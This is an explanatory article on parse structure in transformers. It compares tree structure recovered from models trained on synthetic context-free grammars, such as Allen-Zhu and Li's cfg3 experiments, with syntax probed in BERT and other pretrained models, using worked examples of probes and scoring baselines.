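# Parse structure in grammar-trained transformers and syntax in pretrained language models: how far do they match?

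## What is parse structure, and how is it looked for in a transformer?

Parse structure is the way the words of a sentence, or the symbols of any string that a grammar generates, group into units nested inside larger units. Linguists usually draw it as a tree. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, receives only a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), without the tree, and learns by predicting tokens withheld during training.

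Researchers have nonetheless recovered trees from the internal activity of two kinds of transformer. Some researchers train a grammar-trained model, which is a transformer trained from scratch only on strings from an artificial grammar that they wrote themselves. Others use a pretrained model that learned from natural text, such as BERT (Google, 2018), GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) or a current large language model. Whether the findings match depends a good deal on what counts as finding a tree, so this section starts by describing the trees.

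### A small grammar and its trees

The usual formal account of grouping is the context-free grammar (CFG). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, credit its formalisation to Chomsky in 1956 and, independently, Backus in 1959. A CFG consists of terminals (the words or tokens of the finished string), nonterminals (abstract symbols such as "noun phrase", which never appear in the finished string), a start symbol, and rules that each rewrite one nonterminal as a sequence of symbols. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) adds a probability to every rule, and the probabilities of all the rules for one nonterminal sum to 1. Six rules cover a small corner of English, with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and Det for determiner:

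```
S  → NP VP    1.0
NP → Det N    0.7
NP → NP PP    0.3
PP → P NP     1.0
VP → V NP     0.8
VP → VP PP    0.2
```

In the grammar's word list, Det becomes "the", P becomes "to", V becomes "opens", and N becomes "key", "cabinets" or "door" with probability 1/3 each.

To derive a sentence, start with S and rewrite it as NP VP. Rewrite that NP as NP PP, and the new NP as Det N, which gives "the key". The PP becomes P NP and then "to the cabinets". The VP becomes V NP and then "opens the door". The result is "the key to the cabinets opens the door". Its probability is the product over all the rules in the derivation: 0.3 × 0.7³ × 0.8 for the phrases, times 1/27 for the three nouns, or about 0.003. (The grammar has no rule for number, and would just as happily produce "the cabinets opens the door". A grammar that enforced agreement would need separate symbols for singular and plural phrases.)

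The constituency tree is the record of that derivation. S stands at the top with two branches. The left branch is the subject, "the key to the cabinets", which divides into "the key" and "to the cabinets", and the latter contains "the cabinets". The right branch is "opens the door", which contains "the door". In brackets:

```
(S (NP (NP the key) (PP to (NP the cabinets)))
   (VP opens (NP the door)))
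```

A constituent is a stretch of words that comes from a single nonterminal. Its last token is the constituent end, which papers on synthetic grammars call the NT-end or NT boundary. One token can end several constituents at once. For example, "cabinets" ends "the cabinets", "to the cabinets" and the whole subject.

Some strings have more than one tree. Under the same six rules, "the key opens the door to the cabinets" has two, because "to the cabinets" can attach to "the door" or to the verb phrase. The first derivation uses NP → NP PP where the second uses VP → VP PP, and they are otherwise the same, so the first is more probable by a ratio of 0.3 to 0.2. English parsers constantly encounter such ambiguity, and Jurafsky and Martin rank it as the most serious problem parsers face.

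A dependency tree describes the same sentence without phrases. It links each word to its head, the word it depends on, except for one word, the root, which has no head. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the links of Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that covers more than 100 languages. In that scheme, "opens" is the root of the eight-word toy sentence, and the other seven words each have one link to a head. "Key" and "door" depend on "opens", "cabinets" depends on "key", "to" depends on "cabinets", and each "the" depends on the noun after it.

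The distance between two words in a tree is the number of steps on the path that joins them, and it can be very different from their distance in the string:

| Word pair | Positions apart in the string | Steps in the dependency tree | Steps in the constituency tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| key, opens | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| cabinets, opens | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| to, door | 5 | 4 | 8 |

(The constituency counts follow the path from one word to the other through every symbol between them, including N, V and P.) "Cabinets" is right next to the verb, but "key" is closer to it in both trees. Much of the evidence on syntax in language models depends on cases like this, where the word that is closer in the string is farther away in the tree.

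### Where a tree could be in the network

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each vector with information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "key" carries little more than the word and its position, but further up it also reflects the sentence around it.

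Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every token it has access to, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted average of those tokens' vectors to the token's own vector. At "opens", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "key", four positions back. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, 96 in each of 96 layers, and that training can specialise a head for one type of dependency. The geometry of the hidden states and the pattern of attention between tokens are therefore two natural places to look for a tree.

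The training task also affects which words a hidden state can reflect. GPT-2 and most current large models learn by next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the words so far, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more likely. In such a model, the hidden state at "key" cannot reflect anything to its right. The end of a constituent is therefore an obvious place to look, because it is the first position at which the model has processed the whole constituent. BERT learns by masked-word prediction instead. Training hides some words in a sentence and the model fills them in from both sides, so every hidden state can draw on the entire sentence.

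### Four kinds of evidence

Many studies train a probe, a small supervised model that predicts a linguistic property from hidden states. The experimenter runs annotated sentences through the transformer, stores the hidden states of one layer, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The property might be a part of speech or, for the structural probe, distances in the dependency tree. Success on new sentences is evidence that the layer contains the information in a form simple enough for that probe to read. Millière gives two reasons why this evidence is weaker than it looks. First, a powerful probe may learn the task from its training labels, so Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels as a control and measuring the gap in accuracy. Second, a model may contain information that it does not use. When Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as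 part of speech from a model's activations, how well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the model's own performance fell.

The literature as a whole gives some grounds for the second worry. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the rate hardly varied from one grammatical phenomenon to another. The models' actual accuracy did vary, clearly. If probes measured what models use, one would expect the two to rise and fall together more than they do. (Some of the 85% may also be publication bias, as the review concedes.)

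Other methods build a tree without training a probe. Some treat attention weights as scores for links between words. Perturbed masking, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, hides words and measures how much hiding one changes the model's treatment of another, then computes a tree from the resulting table. These methods don't learn from annotators' trees, so a good match with those trees shows that the model's own weights or predictions already have roughly the same shape. But a tree-building algorithm returns a tree from any table of numbers, even a random one, so a match means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial tree. A pattern in the attention weights, like a pattern that a probe finds, may also have no effect on the model's output.

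Behavioural tests examine only a model's outputs. The most common kind uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one point, one grammatical and one not. For example, a test can compare the probabilities the model gives to "opens" and "open" after "the key to the cabinets". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly prefer "open", because "cabinets" is plural. Preferring "opens" shows that the output respects the structure in this case, but not how the model arrived at it. A model that matched every verb to the first noun in the sentence would also pass without using a parse tree, and detecting that strategy requires further test sentences.

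Only interventions test whether a model's output depends on what the other methods find. The experimenter changes the model's internal activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In work cited by Graichen and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-Jussà located the components that handle subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They pushed the activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones, which flipped the number of the verb that the model predicted. This is good evidence that the model uses those components for agreement, but not yet that it represents a tree, since a signal that means "singular subject" could control the verb without any record of how the subject was built. Interventions are also scarce. The review puts their share at 19% and describes the remaining 81% as purely observational.

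### How to read the scores

Studies that compare trees mostly report one of two scores. The one for dependency trees is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. UUAS is more lenient than the standard score for parsers, which also requires the predicted tree to show correctly which word in each pair is the head.

Suppose a method gets every link in the toy sentence right except that it joins "opens" to "cabinets" instead of "key". Six of the seven links are right, so UUAS is 86%, a high score for an analysis that gets the subject wrong. Joining each word to the next requires no knowledge of English, yet it scores 43%, because three of the seven true links ("the"–"key", "the"–"cabinets" and "the"–"door") join adjacent words.

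The score for constituency trees is unlabelled F1. Precision P is the share of predicted constituents that are in the reference tree, recall R is the share of reference constituents that are in the predicted tree, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Single words do not count, so the toy sentence has seven constituents: the whole sentence, "the key to the cabinets", "the key", "to the cabinets", "the cabinets", "opens the door" and "the door".

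An important baseline is the right-branching tree, which splits off the first word, then the next, and so on to the end. It also has seven constituents, each running from some word to the end of the sentence. Three are correct ("the door", "opens the door" and the whole sentence), so precision, recall and F1 all equal 3/7, or 43%. Some evaluations leave out the whole sentence because every tree gets it right, which lowers the score to 2/6, or 33%. This mechanical tree does so well because English phrases often put a short word first and longer material after it. A score of 45% on English is therefore weak evidence that a method has extracted parse structure from a model.

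At the high end, *Statistical Parsing*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives 73% for a plain PCFG trained on annotated English and above 90% for the best parsers. Those systems learn from thousands of hand-made trees, so their scores are more useful as a ceiling than as a fair comparison.

### The tree that made the string and the tree that an annotator drew

In a synthetic grammar, the reference tree is known because the sampling program builds the tree and reads the string off its leaves. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) describes the leaves as the observable data and the internal nodes as the hidden structure. The experimenter keeps the internal nodes and trains the model only on the leaves. The structure can still be hard to guess. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars whose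 strings run to hundreds of tokens and are so locally ambiguous that parsing them takes dynamic programming, which systematically combines stored partial analyses.

Nobody has such a record for English. Researchers usually use the Penn Treebank (PTB) instead, a corpus of sentences with hand-annotated constituency trees. Jurafsky and Martin explain that linguists generally make such treebanks by correcting the output of an automatic parser by hand. The most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted from constituency trees by a program that uses rules for finding heads. Those rules cannot produce crossing links, even in sentences that need them.

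The annotators' conventions also affect the scores. The Penn Treebank's trees are very flat, with many branches under one node, whereas many extraction methods split every constituent in two. If an annotator drew the toy subject flat, with no separate unit for "the key", the reference would have six constituents, and even the tree in the brackets above would score only 92%. The textbook's miniature grammar instead groups "key to the cabinets" as a unit and puts "the" in front of it. Rewriting the toy grammar that way changes the trees but not the set of strings it generates. Linguists call grammars that generate the same strings weakly equivalent. Scored against the textbook's grouping, the toy tree gets 86%, the same as the dependency analysis that wrongly made the cabinets the subject, even though the toy tree contains no such error.

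Weak equivalence also applies to synthetic data. A model trained only on strings could adopt a different grammar that generates the same set, so it is a real finding when a grammar-trained model's hidden states match the generating tree. But synthetic data does provide a definite tree to look for. If a probe fails to recover it, either the model does not hold the tree or the probe cannot read it. With a pretrained model and the Penn Treebank, the probe may also fail because the model groups the words in a workable way that the annotators did not choose.

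## What is found inside transformers trained on synthetic grammars?

Allen-Zhu and Li made one of the most detailed searches for a known tree inside a grammar-trained model, released in 2023 and published in revised form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They found nearly the whole tree in the models' hidden states, and some attention heads linked the ends of neighbouring constituents. They concluded that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing an ambiguous string. The evidence for the tree and the attention pattern is good, but the conclusion about dynamic programming is less secure. The strongest reason to doubt it comes from one of their own comparison models.

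### The grammars and the models

The main grammars in the study, the cfg3 family, have seven levels, from the start symbol at level 1 to the tokens at level 7. Every nonterminal rewrites as two or three symbols of the next level down, so no symbol can contain itself. The five hard grammars have only three symbols at each level below the start symbol. In the hardest, cfg3f, each nonterminal has three or four equally probable rules. Its median string has 247 tokens, and the longest possible string in the family has 3⁶, or 729.

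The strings are hard to parse because they use only three tokens: 1, 2 and 3. Allen-Zhu and Li's example grammar includes the rules 9 → 3 3 and 8 → 3 3 1, where the numbers 7 and above are nonterminals. The sequence "3 3" could therefore be a finished 9 or an unfinished 8. A following 1 doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since it could complete the 8 or start a new constituent after the 9. These ambiguities accumulate over hundreds of tokens, although the string as a whole almost always has a single tree. Two other grammars in the family, with up to 81 symbols at a level, were much easier to learn, as was a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank.

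Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters) on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly sampled strings. The models could not have memorised the strings, because cfg3f probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ of them.

They compared several versions of the model, which differ in how attention works:

- GPT is the original design, which encodes each token's absolute position.
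- GPT_rel and GPT_rot use newer encodings, based on the distance between tokens.
- GPT_pos learns attention weights that depend only on distance, so they are the same for every string.
- GPT_uni has no attention weights to learn. Each of its eight heads per layer takes a plain average over a fixed window of previous tokens, and the windows run from 1 token to 255.

There was also DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT, which they trained on the same grammars by masked-token prediction.

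### Reading the tree from the hidden states

A token's ancestor at a given level is the nonterminal on that level that produced it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to name every token's ancestor at levels 2 to 6. The probe could not simply read each token's own hidden state. These models process strings from left to right, and the first token's ancestor at level 2 may depend on tokens a hundred positions later. So the probe needs access to the hidden states of the whole string. A full linear map from 300 hidden states of 768 numbers each would have about 230,000 inputs for each prediction, too many to train efficiently. They used a more compact form:

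```
G_i(x) = Σ_r Σ_k  w(r, i→k) · f_r(E_k(x))
```

Here E_k(x) is the hidden state at position k of string x, and f_r is a linear map from a hidden state to one score per nonterminal. The weight w(r, i→k) sets how much position k contributes to the probe's prediction for position i. The index r runs over 16 "heads", each with its own map and weights. The probe computes the weights much as an attention head would, by comparing a vector for position i with a vector for position k, but these vectors depend only on the positions, not the tokens. The weights are therefore fixed after training, which makes the probe linear in the hidden states. If the weights varied with the tokens, the probe could do some of the parsing itself, and its success would be weaker evidence about the model.

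As a control, they trained the same probe on a transformer with random weights. These are the accuracies on cfg3f, in per cent:

| Model | Level 6 (nearest the tokens) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (nearest the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT_rel | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT_rot | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT_pos | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
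| GPT_uni | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Token position probably explains much of the random network's 68.6% accuracy at level 2, which looks high for a choice among three symbols. Three of the four root rules in the printed grammar start with 20, so a probe that always predicts "20" for the first token is right three times in four. The gain over the random network is a better measure of what training added than raw accuracy. For GPT, it is about 50 points at level 4 and 17 at level 2.

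GPT, which scored comparatively poorly near the root, also learned the grammar poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how far each model's next-token probabilities were from the true ones, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On cfg3f, the divergence was 0.00455 per token for GPT and 0.00043 for GPT_rel.

A further test used a diagonal version of the probe, which reads only the hidden state at position i because every other weight is set to zero. A slightly wider version also reads the two neighbouring tokens. At constituent ends, this was enough to identify the constituent's nonterminal accurately, so the models encode a constituent's label at or right beside its last token. The neighbours help in cases like "3 3", where the next tokens may be needed to show that the constituent labelled 9 has ended.

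The probe can also identify which tokens end constituents. At level 5, the full probe scored 98.3% on GPT and 85.6% on the random network. At level 2, the scores were nearly the same, 99.7% and 99.4%, because almost no token ends a constituent that large and "no" is nearly always the right answer.

In cfg3 trees, every token is at the same depth. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the probing on a less balanced family of grammars, chosen so that each sampled string still had a unique tree, and again recovered the ancestors.

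### The DeBERTa result

DeBERTa scores 77.5% at level 2, only nine points above the random network. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a masked token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so it can do well in masked training without working out the top of the tree.

The explanation is plausible, but the result supports a narrower claim than the paper's summary that encoder models like DeBERTa may not learn deep structure well. On cfg3h, an easier grammar in the same family, the probe recovered at least 99.7% of parse-tree ancestors from DeBERTa at every level. The shortfall appears only on the two hardest grammars. DeBERTa also did badly on the diagonal probe, but that test suits left-to-right models better, because a model that reads in both directions can store a constituent's label at any of its tokens, and nothing favors the last one.

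By contrast, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found that encoder-only models trained by masked prediction on tree-generated sequences learned to approximate the exact inference algorithm. However, their trees all had the same shape, which removes much of the difficulty of parsing. Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that the best possible predictor of a masked token in PCFG data does use a full parsing algorithm, so the limit is in what models learn in training rather than in the task. DeBERTa's result is best read as a failure of one model and training recipe on very ambiguous strings.

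### Attention from one constituent end to another

Attention weights in these models depend mostly on distance. Some heads attend to tokens a few positions back and others to tokens much further back. Raw weights are misleading because a head that attends more to nearby tokens will also attend more to nearby constituent ends, whether or not it responds to constituents.

Allen-Zhu and Li therefore averaged each head's attention over all pairs of tokens at the same distance, then subtracted that average from each pair's attention weight. For example, if a head gives 2% of its attention, on average, to the token ten positions back, but 5% when both tokens are constituent ends, the corrected value for such a pair is 3 percentage points.

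The corrected attention is strongest towards constituent ends and falls off quickly for tokens one or two positions from an end. It is stronger still when the attending token is also a constituent end. Among pairs of ends, it is stronger between those that are adjacent in the tree, even when one closes a much larger constituent than the other. Different layers specialise in different levels of the grammar. Heads with this bias towards constituent ends are called boundary-linking heads. The bias is statistical and is added to a strong preference for certain distances, so a boundary-linking head may still place most of its attention elsewhere.

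### Why a parser would need those links

The partial analyses that a dynamic-programming parser stores have the form DP(i, j, a), which equals 1 if the tokens from i+1 to j can come from the nonterminal a, and 0 otherwise. Larger stretches follow from smaller ones:

```
DP(k, j, a) = 1  if the grammar has a rule a → b c
                 and some i between k and j such that
                 DP(k, i, b) = 1  and  DP(i, j, c) = 1
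```

(Rules with three symbols on the right work the same way, with two split points.)

Suppose a string starts "3 3 3 2" and the grammar has the rules 9 → 3 3, 7 → 3 2 and 11 → 9 7. Tokens 1 and 2 can form a 9, so DP(0, 2, 9) = 1. Tokens 3 and 4 can form a 7, so DP(2, 4, 7) = 1. The rule 11 → 9 7 combines the 9 and the 7 into an 11, so DP(0, 4, 11) = 1.

A left-to-right transformer can record the 9 at position 2, where the 9 ends. The 7 isn't complete until position 4, so the model can't establish the 11 before then. To carry out that merge at position 4, attention has to bring the record of the 9 forward from position 2. The most direct way is for a head at position 4 to attend to position 2, which links the end of one constituent to the end of the adjacent one. Close to the root, the same kind of merge can span a hundred tokens or more.

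Generating a string requires a second set of stored answers, for which symbols can come next. Suppose an 11 can start right after position k, and the next two tokens are "3 3". These tokens can form a 9, so the rule 11 → 9 7 allows a 7 to follow. To work this out, the model has to combine the newly finished 9 with what it had established at position k, where the preceding symbol ends. That symbol may be at a different level of the tree. The corrected attention is also stronger for links of this kind.

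### Do the models run this algorithm?

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that any dynamic-programming parser must store answers and combine them. The probes recover information that matches what such a parser would store, and the attention patterns match how it would read that information. Allen-Zhu and Li don't claim to have identified a particular algorithm, since a parser can fill in the stored answers in exponentially many orders. Their claim is therefore modest, but also hard to refute, because so many different computations would satisfy it.

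Some of the probing result would hold for almost any successful method. A model that predicts the next token of a cfg3f string almost perfectly has to track somehow which constituents are complete, because the possible next tokens depend on them. The more informative findings are that a linear probe can recover the constituent labels and that it can do so at the constituent ends. The model could still compute those labels in many different ways.

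GPT_uni uses the same attention for every string, so its attention cannot favour constituent ends. The probe still recovers ancestors from its hidden states as well as from those of GPT_rel, scoring 93.5% for both at level 2 and slightly higher for GPT_uni at levels 3 to 5. A transformer therefore does not need attention heads that link constituent boundaries to build hidden states from which a probe can recover the tree.

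How GPT_uni manages this is unclear, but averages over overlapping spans can be combined to recover information about shorter spans. For example, subtracting the last token from three times the average of the last three tokens gives the sum of the two before it. Twelve layers of such averages, with nonlinear processing in between, could relay a constituent's label to later positions without any head that singles out the constituent's end.

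The case that the other models perform something like dynamic programming depends on finding both a readable tree and boundary-linking heads, and neither is as diagnostic as it first appears. If GPT_uni also performs something like dynamic programming, then the algorithm doesn't require boundary-linking heads, and their presence in GPT_rel is weaker evidence for it. If GPT_uni does something else, then a readable tree isn't evidence for dynamic programming.

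Flexible attention may still help with prediction. GPT_uni's KL divergence on cfg3f was 0.00112, more than twice GPT_rel's but only a quarter of the original GPT's. Allen-Zhu and Li take the gap between the fixed-attention models and GPT_rel as a sign that position alone is not enough, though they call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" in the abstract of the 2025 version. The comparison is imperfect because GPT_uni has fewer heads and wider hidden states than the others, and Allen-Zhu and Li ran each training experiment only once.

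Results from a single training run could depend on the model's random starting point. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained 30 small transformers on the same Python-like grammar from different random starting points. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the attention layers of different two-layer models averaged about 0.25, compared with more than 0.5 for the feedforward layers. This suggests that models can learn the same grammar with rather different internals. However, the measure compares activations rather than attention patterns, so it doesn't show that boundary links would appear in some runs and not others.

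An intervention would be more decisive. One could cut the link from position 4 to position 2 in a trained GPT_rel and check whether its predictions fail specifically where they depend on that merge. One could also overwrite the record of a 9 with that of an 8. The printed grammar has the rules 11 → 9 7 and 11 → 8 8, so inside an 11 the model should then continue with an 8 instead of a 7. Allen-Zhu and Li report no experiment of either kind. In GPT_uni they replaced the whole attention mechanism before training, which shows that a model can work without boundary links, but not whether a model that has such links relies on them.

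Later studies of grammar-trained models have mostly added more probing. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, also found the information that classical parsers use and showed that it emerges layer by layer. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for signs of the inside-outside algorithm, a probabilistic relative of the recurrence above. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens, computing the probability that each nonterminal generates each stretch of the string. The outside pass then works downwards, using the rest of the string to discard analyses that looked right locally.

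Parley's models had 6 or 12 layers and learned to predict the last token of a string. In both sizes, the nonterminal nearest the root became readable by about the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction. This is roughly the order in which the two passes would run. Comparing training sets supports this reading. Three layers were enough for the best possible prediction when every training string had the same tree shape, but when the shapes varied, Parley could not get a three-layer model to predict that well, even with wider layers and long training. Working out which tree applies therefore seems to take extra computation. But this evidence also comes from probes and learning curves, and Parley did not alter any activations.

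Researchers who did intervene were studying different questions. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), they switched off single components during syntactic transformations. Several heads contributed to each transformation and none was indispensable, while feedforward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect. If boundary-linking heads were similarly redundant, removing one at a time might reveal little. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that disabling heads that link verbs to their subjects in pretrained models had only a slightly larger effect on one measure than disabling random heads. The difference was clearer on a measure based on all possible next words.

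Theorists have since shown that transformers can do this kind of parsing. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer in which individual neurons hold the DP(k, j, a) values and attention heads collect the parts of each constituent. This proves that suitable weights exist but does not show that training finds them. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), also theoretical, cites Allen-Zhu and Li as having shown by probing that transformers "simulate a dynamic program", which is a stronger claim than their probes can establish.

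### Which parts of the grammar come first

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran their probe on the models' earlier layers and at intervals during training. The probe could recover levels near the tokens from the lower layers, but levels near the root only from the deeper ones. Levels near the tokens also became recoverable earlier in training. After 2,500 steps, the probe's accuracy in recovering ancestors from GPT was 99.5% at level 6 and 84.2% at level 5. At levels 3 and 2 it was 59.9% and 68.7%, almost exactly the same as on the random network. By 50,000 steps, accuracy at those two levels had risen to 84.4% and 80.5%.

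Learning overlapped across levels, though. Level 5 was still improving, to 97.5%, while the model was learning the levels above it. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to feedback from deeper layers, which helps correct features in lower ones, and they warn against concluding that the layers could be trained one at a time.

Parley found more distinct stages, in a setting simple enough to predict them. The grammar had three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and the test strings had 27 tokens. At first the models used only the two tokens before the one being predicted, and could not distinguish cases where the last three tokens formed a constituent from cases where only the last two did. Parley's formulas imply that this leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens. Recognising the preceding constituent removes the ambiguity and reduces the number to 2.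 Using the next level of rules reduces it to about 1.4, and using the full grammar reduces it to 1.3. The models' error fell in steps, with plateaus that matched these stages, and at each stage the nonterminal needed for it became readable at the end of its constituent.

Schulz and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result in *Unraveling Syntax* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They divide a grammar into subgrammars. An inner subgrammar consists of a set of nonterminals and all the rules needed to expand them. For example, the rules for NP, PP and the words they use form an inner subgrammar of the previous section's toy English grammar. They prove that a model's KL divergence from the whole grammar is the sum of its divergences on the top-level subgrammars and on any fixed strings between them, and that each subgrammar's divergence divides further in the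 same way. If the model treats a subgrammar identically wherever it occurs, that subgrammar's term in the sum is the divergence on it multiplied by how often it occurs.

Schulz and colleagues then trained small transformers and tracked the error on each subgrammar separately. The error fell on all the subgrammars at the same time, although they had thought a model might master the simpler ones first. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee this result, but it follows if a training step that improves the model on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another. Schulz and colleagues believe their models met this condition but did not test it. Their models were also tiny, and none of their grammars was ambiguous.

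Schulz and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Cagnetta and Wyart, who found stages like Parley's, and point out that the models in that work predicted only the last token and its grammars had no recursion. These differences can't fully explain the disagreement, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models predicted every token and still learned the lower levels first. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. The error on a large subgrammar includes the error on the smaller ones inside it, so it starts to fall as soon as the model learns the small parts, even if the model has learned nothing about how they combine. A probe for the larger constituent's label would still fail at that point. Subgrammars that sit side by side could also improve together while the model learns each from the bottom up.

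*Unraveling Syntax* varies nesting depth, which is fixed in cfg3. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested parentheses until its average error was very low, then tested it on unusually long strings. The correct next-token probabilities were the same in every test. The model's error stayed low when the strings grew longer without deeper nesting, but rose when the nesting deepened, largely regardless of what came before the nested part.

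## How well can a tree be read from a pretrained model's hidden states?

A small linear probe trained on BERT's hidden states can recover about four-fifths of the dependency links in English newspaper sentences, compared with three-fifths for an untrained network. Later work has shown that part of this success depends on the meanings of the words, and that the probe favours links between nearby words. It still makes mistakes on newer models, with sentences as simple as "the mouse by the cat moves".

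### Distances that encode a tree

Two words in a dependency tree share a link exactly when they are one step apart, so the distances between words determine the tree's links. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used this fact to look for trees in hidden states. Their structural probe tests whether the distance between two words' hidden states can match the number of steps between the words in the tree.

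Hidden states also carry information about meaning, position and much else, so their raw distances are unlikely to match. The probe therefore multiplies every hidden state by a matrix B before measuring:

```
d_B(i, j)² = |B(h_i − h_j)|²
```

Here h_i is the hidden state of word i, a list of m numbers (1,024 in BERT-large). B has k rows and m columns, so it turns each hidden state into k numbers. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between two such lists. Training leaves the transformer alone and adjusts only B, to minimise

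```
loss = Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |
```

where s runs over annotated sentences, n_s is the number of words in sentence s, and d_T(i, j) is the number of steps between words i and j in its tree. Dividing by n_s² stops long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating.

To get a tree for a new sentence, the experimenter computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop.

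Take the sentence "the old door opens". "The" and "old" both depend on "door", and "door" depends on "opens". Suppose the hidden states have only three numbers each, and the third is simply the word's position:

```
the   = ( 1, 0, 1)      old   = ( 0, 1, 2)
door  = ( 0, 0, 3)      opens = (−1, 0, 4)
```

Suppose also that training finds a B that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third:

| Word pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
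|---|---|---|---|
| the, old | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| the, door | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| the, opens | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| old, door | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| old, opens | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| door, opens | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Before B is applied, the three shortest links that join all the words are "the"–"old", "old"–"door" and "door"–"opens". This tree joins each word to the next, and its "the"–"old" link is wrong. After B is applied, the three shortest links all meet at "door", and the tree is correct. One distance is still wrong, since "the" and "opens" are 4 apart instead of 2. The sum counts this error of 2 twice, once for each order of the pair, so the loss is 2 × 2/16 = 0.25, down from 2.75 without B.

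With a third row, B could map the three links to perpendicular directions and bring the loss to zero. The squared distance between any two of the outer words would then be 1 + 1 = 2, as in the tree. Unsquared distances could never match this tree exactly, because "door" would have to lie halfway between "the" and "old" and also halfway between "the" and "opens", which would put "old" and "opens" at the same point. Hewitt and Manning squared the distances for a practical reason, which was that it gave better results.

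Finding a B that fits one sentence is easy, because many choices of B can fit a few points in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The real test is whether a single B also works on sentences the probe was not trained on.

Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe of the same kind, in which the squared length |Bh_i|² should match the number of steps from word i to the root. Of two linked words, the one nearer the root is the head.

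### What the probe found in BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on Penn Treebank sentences, with the trees converted to dependencies. They compared BERT with ELMo, a slightly older language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention, and with several baselines that could not have learned any syntax from context:

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 |
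| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 |

BERT-large beats the best baseline by about 23 points, though the comparison isn't perfectly matched because the baseline is an untrained layer on top of ELMo's vectors rather than an untrained BERT. The depth probe identified the sentence's root 90.1% of the time from layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the same baseline. The tree information was also compact, since allowing B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain, even though BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions.

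The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that the models embed entire syntax trees. That description is generous, since a score of 82.5% leaves about three wrong links in a typical 20-word sentence. But the result shows that one fixed linear map, learned from some sentences, gives the hidden states of other sentences a roughly tree-shaped geometry.

The best layers were near the middle of the network, and later studies mostly found the same. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 56 studies that reported where probes worked best, and the middle layers were the most common answer. Their review also shows that the field depends heavily on BERT and its variants, which account for 58% of all the results they collected.

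### Probes for constituents

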